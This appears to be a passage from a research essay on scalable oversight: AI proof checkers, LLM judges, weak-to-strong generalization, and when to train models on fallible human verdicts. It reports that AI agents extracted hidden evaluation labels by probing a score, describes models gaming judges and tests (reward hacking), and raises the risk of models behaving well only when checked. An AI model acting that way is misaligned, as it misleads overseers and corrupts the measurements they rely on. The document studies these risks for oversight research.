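OSVerify was also run with newer models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found mistakes in all 11. Experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions still held after corrections. Rejecting every paper with a confirmed mistake would therefore have meant discarding 11 sound results, so a thorough search for errors is only useful if someone can tell which errors matter. The list of confirmed mistakes also doesn't show how many false alarms the experts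 had to dismiss.

### Breaking a proof into parts

A long proof is hard to check partly because a step on page 20 may depend on the exact wording of a lemma on page 3. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as a series of modules in ordinary language, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. A model then checks each module, assuming that the earlier ones it relies on are correct. A final step determines which of the reported errors count.

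In one competition proof, a lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number $d$ and its opposite $-d$. A later step used the lemma as if it proved that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set $\{1,-2\}$ satisfies the first condition but not the second. In the rewritten proof, the lemma was next to the step that misused it, and the checker noticed the difference.

Rewriting an argument can introduce errors too, because the model may repair or distort the original. This is the natural-language version of misformalization. Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the rewrite with the original and fix any differences, but that model can also make mistakes.

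They tested the method on 16 refereed proofs from First Proof, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 known errors. It found 66 percent of the errors, and 77 percent of the errors it reported were real. An AI judge that read the whole proof at once found 54 percent, and 76 percent of its reports were real. The difference of about three errors found could easily be chance. The test included only proofs the referees agreed on, which left out the borderline cases where people most need help. Because only three of the proofs were correct, a checker that accepted all three might still reject up to about 70 percent of correct proofs in general.

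The second, larger test used 100 mathematics papers containing a total of 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. After eight attempts per paper with a smaller model, both methods still missed roughly 40 percent of these errors, though breaking up the proofs worked better than reading them whole.

Checking an answer part by part works less well when correct parts don't guarantee a correct answer. A legal answer, for example, can state every fact correctly and still apply the wrong rule. The extended version of the confirmation bias study describes an AI system that split answers about law, surgery and Lojban into separate facts, looked up each one online and combined the results. It did no better than asking a model the question directly.

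### A checker that accepts 17 proofs out of 214

AI judges can also work alone, which is tempting when there is more work than people can read. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes how they can compare two answers or score a single one, as human raters do. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer systems in which the judge carries out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), many evaluations treat AI judges' verdicts as ground truth even though the judges make systematic errors, for example because of the order of the answers.

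QED, a system that writes and checks proofs for open problems, has one of the best records (An, Ye and colleagues, *QED*, 2026). Its checker first compares the theorem word by word with the original problem, looks up every citation and examines the structure of the argument. It then goes through the proof step by step. Using GPT-5.5, the checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17.

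This is a very good result for a mathematician who reads only the accepted proofs, but 17 successes in a row are still compatible with up to about 20 percent of accepted proofs being wrong. The uncertainty is larger if several of the 17 prove the same result, which is likely, since QED solved only five of its 18 research projects.

The experts' verdicts don't show how many right proofs the checker threw away. That depends on the 197 rejected proofs, for which An and colleagues report no expert review. All of these possibilities fit their results equally well:

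| Right proofs among the 197 rejected | Wrong proofs accepted | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 17 | 0 | 50% |
| 68 | 0 | 20% |

A checker can always avoid false acceptances by accepting only the clearest cases, or nothing at all. False rejections matter relatively little for QED, because it can write another proof. They would matter more if a mathematician had spent months on the rejected proof. In training, a checker that rejects every unfamiliar method would teach the model to avoid such methods. Experts could estimate the rate of false rejections by reading a random sample of the rejected proofs, but the checker was meant to spare them this tedious work.

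### How much expert labor a judge can save

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model is right. Experts are expensive and an older model is almost free to use, so the developer has the older model judge every answer and experts judge a small random sample. If the older model's acceptance rate on that sample is 6 percentage points higher than the experts', the developer subtracts 6 points from its acceptance rate across all the answers.

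This removes the judge's bias, but it may not save much work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited free verdicts, the developer still needs at least a share

$$1-\rho^2$$

of the expert labels that would give the same precision without the judge. They also proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model is right. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of expert labels.

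For example, take 100 answers from a model that is right 90 percent of the time. Here are three judges that all agree with the truth on 90 of the 100:

| What the judge rejects | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| 5 of the 10 wrong answers and 5 right ones | about 800 |
| All 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones | about 560 |

Even the last judge, which rejects every wrong answer, also rejects just as many right ones. Without the experts, the developer can't tell whether a rejected answer is actually wrong.

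The theorem assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that experts label a random sample, and that the estimate must be correct on average whatever the judge's biases. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task, which is the easiest assumption to avoid. If checking is easier than solving, an older model can judge answers more accurately than the new model produces them. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the possible saving from a factor of two to four. When Dorner and colleagues tested real models on exam questions and chat answers, the saving almost always stayed below a factor of two. The exception was a leading model judging a much weaker one.

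The limit applies to measuring how good a model is on average, so a weak critic could still help someone find a mistake in a particular proof. The limit also applies to hired raters. If they are less accurate than the model, they save no more expert labor than an equally inaccurate program would.

Using the weaker judge without any expert labels can be much worse. Suppose the judge's answers serve as the key for 100 two-choice questions, and 80 of those answers are right. Models A and B both get those 80 questions right, but A gets only 5 of the other 20 right, while B gets 15. Model B is better, with 95 right answers to A's 85. But a model loses a point each time it gives a right answer where the judge was wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 85.

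### Errors that the model and its checker share

A checker can be accurate in general and still miss the mistakes a particular model makes. In early versions of QED, An and colleagues used the same model to write proofs and to check them in a separate session. The checker often missed subtle flaws, which the researchers attributed to the writer and checker sharing the same habits of reasoning. QED can use models from different companies to reduce this problem, although earlier studies of AI judges found that models from different companies also share many errors.

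Checking can work even when the same model wrote the proof. GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the 17 proofs that experts upheld. The later checker had much more specific instructions, such as looking up each cited theorem at its source, and a model can follow those even if it judged the argument correct when writing it. Looking up a source also gives the checker information from outside the model's memory.

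Changing the procedure can help more than repeating a check with a better model. Nie and colleagues describe a paper on the Manin constant, a number attached to elliptic curves, in which human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed an error. The AI reviewers included leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OSVerify found the error using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 12 rounds may have shared a weakness that a different procedure avoided. But Liu helped develop OSVerify, and a single success doesn't show how often it misses errors that ordinary reviews catch.

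Shared errors are especially dangerous in training. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, warn that a strong model trained by a weaker one can become confidently wrong where its teacher has blind spots. Shared errors can also make many reassuring safety studies much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

Better models also make better checkers, so what people can check could grow along with what models can do. Barkallah and colleagues found that their method kept its advantage over a plain AI judge when they replaced a small model with larger ones. But a better model's remaining errors are harder to see, and Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) note in *JudgeBench* that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges. None of these studies tracked both what models can do and what people can check on the same kind of task over several generations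 of models, so it isn't clear which is growing faster. The evidence that these tools help is strongest in mathematics, where a checker can point to a particular step and an expert can confirm that it is wrong.

Researchers could measure shared errors directly by having several models write proofs and then check every proof, including their own, while experts establish which proofs are wrong. If a model accepts more of its own wrong proofs than equally subtle wrong proofs by other models, it shouldn't be the only one checking its work. Experts would still have to look for errors that all the models accept, and they may miss some of those errors too.

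## Choosing where to train on human judgment

Once developers know how often people accept wrong answers, they have to decide whether to train a model on those people's verdicts. They should decide separately for each narrow kind of task. "Coding" is too broad, because someone who reliably notices a broken button may miss a security hole. Developers who looked only at that person's average accuracy on coding tasks would not see that training on the verdicts rewards insecure programs whose buttons work.

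### What to measure

The developer needs a sample of the model's current answers, each marked right or wrong by the best experts available. The usual judges then mark the same answers, which gives the share of right answers they accept, $t$, and the share of wrong answers they accept, $f$. The sample must contain many wrong answers to give a good estimate of $f$. If the judges reject all of 60 wrong answers, $f$ is probably below 5 percent. To show that it is probably below 1 percent, they would have to reject all of about 300.

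Developers next need to find out whether the judges' mistakes follow a pattern that a model could learn. They can detect some patterns without ground truth by rewording answers, which shouldn't change the verdict. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on another model's scores for its reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased its answers, 43 percent of its gain in reward vanished. Developers can also submit answers that deserve to fail. When the answers were only single symbols or stock opening phrases, GPT-4o as a judge wrongly accepted them 14.6 percent of the time on average, and Llama-3-70B did so 80.6 percent of the time. People are unlikely to approve a single symbol, but developers can test them with wrong answers that are long, confident or flattering.

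A blind spot does less harm if it is inconsistent. In the arithmetic experiments, rewarding the word "python" ruined a model, but rewarding it only half the time did not. So rotating judges with different blind spots might help, though nobody seems to have tested this with people.

The time each judgment takes matters because training needs so many of them. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained small models in runs of about three hours, and each run required scoring roughly 61,000 answers. A person who spent two minutes on each answer would need about 2,000 hours. Refereeing 61,000 research proofs at a day and a half each would take one person more than 400 years. Developers usually get around this with a reward model, which adds its own mistakes to the raters'.

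Finally, the developer should ask whether a mistake can be reversed. A programmer can undo a bad change to a website in minutes, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model once people have copied its files.

### Measuring again after training

Training changes the model's answers, so the first measurement goes out of date. Rad and colleagues note that both acceptance rates may drift.

Plesner and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced their Python tests with an AI judge that predicted whether each program would pass. With a small judge, the model's real score rose from 0.49 to 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, even though the judge's scores kept rising. With a larger judge, the real score finished at 0.87, close to the 0.88 reached with the Python tests. They did only one training run with each judge. Both judges recognized over 90 percent of the right answers, so a developer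 who measured only $t$ would have had no reason to prefer the larger one.

A developer can find this out by doing a short trial run and then having experts judge a fresh sample of answers. A higher $f$ is not enough reason to stop, because the model may also be making fewer mistakes. The number to watch is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, $(1-p)f$, where $p$ is the share that are right. If this falls, people are receiving fewer undetected errors in the same number of answers. If it rises along with approval, the model is probably learning to produce wrong answers that the judges accept.

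Trial runs are also the best way to choose between judges. Gupta and Joshi report that a much more accurate checker of maths answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge that used checklists was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark, yet training with it produced better models.

### Six options

Developers can go down this list and take the first option whose condition holds. The order favors rewards that take little effort to produce and are hard to game.

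1. **A program's verdict**, if the program tests what users want and serious attempts to cheat it fail.
2. **Later outcomes**, if they arrive in large numbers while the model is still worth training.
3. **Human ratings**, if people accept right answers much more often than wrong ones, both before and after a trial run.
4. **Assisted judgments**, if people with the tool are more accurate than the same people without it and than the model alone.
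5. **A training proxy**, an easier-to-check task, if skill at it has carried over to similar tasks that somebody can check.
6. **No training on the task**, with limits on how people use the model for it.

Even the first condition takes work to meet. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5 percent of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Such gaps can be easy to close. In one set of tasks for AI agents, tightening the graders cut successful cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing honest success. Programs that compare a final answer with a key tend to make the opposite mistake of rejecting right answers, which wastes good attempts but doesn't teach the model to deceive anyone. They accept 86 to 93 percent of right answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58 percent in general science, mostly because the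 same answer can be written in different ways.

Human ratings suit tasks such as light fiction, where the developer mainly wants people's approval. For writing that must meet specialists' standards, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to learn a reward that recognizes expert work, because models optimized without a reliable check tend to write fluently but badly.

Assisted judgments depend on the quality of the assistance. *Writing-Zero* (2025) automates this assistance for creative writing by training a judge model to write a critique before it chooses between two texts, and then training writing models on its choices. Rubrics are another common aid, but they can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that in the medical study where a strong AI judge stayed accurate throughout training, judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of the questions. The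 AI judge had followed a rubric that left out something important.

Experts can also compensate for a weak reward by checking a small share of the answers. In one study, models trained on their own majority answers, which usually ends in collapse. Correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented the collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately instead of at random.

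### Training on easier problems

If no source of reward is good enough for a task, a developer can train the model on a related task and hope that the skill carries over. The simplest option is an easier version of the same task. For example, people might reward short proofs that they can check, hoping that the model also gets better at long ones.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses people's judgments on easy problems to train an evaluator, which then ranks or rewards answers to harder problems, so people never have to judge the hard ones. This could work if the evaluator learns to recognize a bad step, since a bad step in a long proof may look much like one in a short proof. The method also depends on people judging the easy problems well.

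Two studies disagree about the value of training on hard questions, but neither suggests that training on easy ones is enough. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, based on how thousands of models had done on them. Training on either easy or hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the whole range. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on the hardest two of five difficulty levels did better at every level than models trained on the easier three.

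Both studies measured how hard questions are to answer, which can differ a lot from how hard the answers are to check. A competition problem that is hard for a model to solve is trivial to grade with an answer key, so developers can train on very hard problems as long as somebody has the answers. Training on hard cases is a problem only in tasks where nobody can grade them.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

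A developer could also train a model on unreliable judgments and hope that it becomes more accurate than the judges. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of the human judge. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

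They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{strong model's score with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher's score}}.$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student, a large model, would be right 90 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 75 percent when trained on the teacher's labels, the PGR is $15/30$, or 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would score 60 percent and have a PGR of zero. A PGR of 0.5 can sound better than it is, since this student still gets 25 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 10 percent if its labels had been correct.

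The student can beat its teacher because it may have already learned most of what it needs in its original training, so the labels mainly specify the task. If a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets the sarcastic ones wrong, a large model may still learn what makes a review positive and classify the sarcastic ones correctly.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. For the widest gap between teacher and student, an added training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised median recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent. The preference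 result is the least encouraging for training that depends on oversight, because reward models do the same task.

Students of much weaker teachers also got worse when they trained for too long, as they began to copy the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the strong model should not be trained too much and that the weak model must be well calibrated.

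It isn't clear whether the method works better or worse as the gap between models and their judges widens. For a given teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less of it in chess. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the gap widened.

Burns and colleagues also point out two ways their experiment may be too easy. Their large models were trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, but a model with superhuman skills may have no such examples. A future model will also probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which makes human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's.

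### Very high scores, with the answers available

More recently, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels for chat preferences. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about \$18,000.

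But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score computed from the correct labels. They used this score to choose a method, so their choice depended on the labels even though the student never trained on them. Some agents also extracted labels by changing their answer on a single example and watching whether the score rose or fell. Developers training a model on work that people can't check have no such score.

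Results on other tasks are a better guide to what those developers could expect. Two of the agents' methods were tested on checking maths and code. One also worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the large model's own judgments well enough, so a better attempt might succeed.

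### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Developers already train models heavily on maths and code, where programs supply the rewards. If this training also improved models' judgment in other areas, developers could often avoid human ratings.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in maths did not carry their gains over to other fields. The training method seems to matter a lot. When they trained one model on maths by reinforcement learning, its average on four tests that need little reasoning rose from 45.7 to 53.2. More than half of that rise came from one test of conversational question answering, and the score for following instructions barely moved, from 69.2 to 70.0. When they instead trained the same model to imitate worked solutions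 to the same problems, the average fell to between 21 and 29.

Yin and colleagues compared checkable and open-ended training more directly. They trained the same small model with different prompts and rewards, then tested its maths and conversation. The chat score below is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Training | Maths score | Chat score |
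|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems, checked by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Maths problems, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on maths alone improved conversation considerably. Using the PGR formula, it achieved 45 percent of the gain from direct chat training on one chat benchmark and 71 percent on another. More checkable data didn't seem to help, since another model trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3.

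The comparison probably favors the reward model. It was trained on people's preferences, and the AI judge that graded the conversations may share some of them. The untrained model was also so poor at conversation that some of the gain from training on maths may have come from simply learning to give complete answers.

Neither study tests the transfer that developers most need, which is to tasks where people struggle to check the answer. Huan and colleagues used tasks with known answers, and people can judge ordinary chat fairly well. A model could improve at both without getting better at deciding what an ambiguous experiment means.

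Even a real improvement may have little to do with what the proxy was supposed to teach. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose maths score rose by 29.1 points when it was trained on correct rewards and by 21.4 points when it was trained on random ones. Researchers still disagree about why, and the effect mostly disappeared in other model families. Anyone testing a training proxy should train a second copy of the model on random rewards and see how much of the improvement it also shows.

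### Confirming transfer to a task nobody can check

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the results of finished experiments, hoping to improve its judgment about which experiments to trust. Someone has to evaluate that judgment to find out whether the training worked, but the developer chose a proxy task because people are bad at such evaluations. Performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't solve this problem, because calculating it requires a score on the true task after training with correct labels, which the developer doesn't have.

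Sandwiching is a partial solution for tasks that only experts can check. For example, developers might train a model on proxies and on ratings from people without legal training, then have lawyers grade its contract advice. The lawyers' verdicts must stay out of training, and developers shouldn't use them repeatedly to choose between methods, or they will end up with a method that suits those particular questions.

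Problems that have been solved but not published can be used to test a model's research judgment as well as its proofs. A laboratory could give the model the early notes from a finished project and compare its conclusions with what the team eventually found. These projects are scarce, so any estimate of the model's accuracy would be rough. If the model reaches the right conclusion in 18 of 20 projects, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.

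It also helps to test the model on tasks at several distances from the proxy. If it keeps 80 percent of its improvement on slightly harder tasks, 60 percent on harder ones and 40 percent on harder ones still, a developer should expect it to keep little on the hardest. A steady 80 percent would be more encouraging. But this assumes that the trend continues, and in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the trend for language tasks would have been a poor predictor of the results for chess.

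All these tests use targets that somebody can check, and that may be a crucial difference from the real target. A model could learn to reason carefully when people can discover the answer and to say whatever sounds plausible when they can't. The tests can therefore rule out bad proxies, but they give much weaker reasons to trust a proxy that passes.

### Four tasks worked through

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the decision works. "Before" and "after" mean before and after a trial run that used the judge's verdicts as the reward.

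| | Bug fix | Research proof | Ten-year forecast | Safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Automated tests | Expert referees | Expert panel | Senior researchers |
| Model is right, before and after | 60%, then 80% | 20%, then 25% | Unknown | Unknown |
| True acceptance rate | 95% | 90% | 60%, on old forecasts | 90%, on planted errors |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 30%, then 40% | 10%, then 40% | 55% on old forecasts, then unknown | 45% on planted errors, then unknown |
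| Cost or delay of one check | Seconds | 1.5 expert days | Ten years | Several months of work |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Usually | Usually, but later work may rely on it | Depends on the decision | Perhaps not |
| Choice | Train on the tests | Train on machine-checked proofs | Train on short-term forecasts | Don't train on approval; restrict use |

In the bug-fix example, wrong patches became more likely to pass the tests, but wrongly accepted patches fell from 12 to 8 in every 100 because the model made fewer mistakes, so training on the tests is reasonable. Maintainers should still read a sample of the patches for faults that tests can't detect. If the code controlled a pacemaker, 8 in 100 would be far too many, and the developer would need stricter tests or a formal proof before using the patches.

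In the research proof case, the referees' verdicts start out much more reliable than the tests, and a developer who stopped measuring there would choose to train on them. After the trial, most of the proofs the referees approve are wrong. They approve 52.5 in every 100, up from 26, which looks like progress, but 30 of those are wrong, up from 8. Training on proofs that a computer can check avoids this problem. The referees' time is then better used checking a few hundred written proofs to see whether the skill has carried over.

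A ten-year forecast counts as right here if it comes closer to the outcome than a simple historical average. The panel's record on old forecasts is barely better than chance, and nobody can check its judgments of the model's new forecasts until 2036. The developer can train the model on thousands of questions that resolve within months, then use forecasts from a few years ago as a rough test of its longer-range accuracy, as long as the model hasn't learned the outcomes. Planners can use the model's ten-year forecasts as one opinion among several, preferably for decisions they can revise.

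Suppose one in ten assessments that call a model safe is wrong. Out of every 100 assessments, reviewers with these rates would approve 81 correct ones and 4.5 wrong ones, so about one approval in 19 would be a mistake. Lowering the false acceptance rate to 1 percent would reduce that to about one in 800. To demonstrate a rate that low, the developer would have to test the reviewers on about 300 assessments known to be wrong, and the reviewers would have to catch every one. Researchers would have to plant these errors, because they can't find that many real ones.

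Benchmarks can stand in for some of the missing evidence. Anthropic has had Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception, while acknowledging that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". A better score is useful evidence for an assessment, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give it. Until people can measure how well they make that decision, the model can look for flaws in assessments that people write. If it misses one, reviewers are no worse off than before, as long as they don't assume an assessment is sound because the model found no flaws.

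### The cost of not training

The main objection to this procedure is that it would make models worst at the work that most needs good judgment. A model trained only on checkable tasks might write an excellent simulation of an epidemic but choose poor assumptions for it. Results from Yin and colleagues suggest that the loss could be large, since training on checkable tasks gave the model a chat score about half as high as direct training did. If building more powerful models is easier to check than making them safe, the procedure would also speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

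People will still use a model for tasks left out of its training, asking the same chatbot about their code and their divorce. Training on other tasks can also affect the answers they get. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on either chat or maths changed how the model did the other. A habit of pleasing raters could spread between tasks in the same way.

This objection is strong for everyday advice and planning, where an imperfect reward may be much better than none. The worked example of training on fallible judges also supports it, because accuracy rose from 60 to 89 percent before it began to fall. A developer who can run regular expert checks can get most of that gain and then stop training.

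For other tasks, the choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose training on human ratings raises the share of right answers from 40 to 50 percent, but also makes wrong answers so convincing that reviewers accept 70 percent of them instead of 30. If reviewers accept 90 percent of right answers in both cases, they accept 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones out of every 100 the model gives. The training is worthwhile only if a right answer helps nearly twice as much as a wrong one hurts. Suggestions for a birthday speech easily meet that standard, because a bad one does almost no harm. But wrongly assessing a dangerous model as safe could do far more harm than many correct assessments could make up for, so a model that writes visibly bad assessments is safer than one that has learned to make them convincing even when they are wrong.
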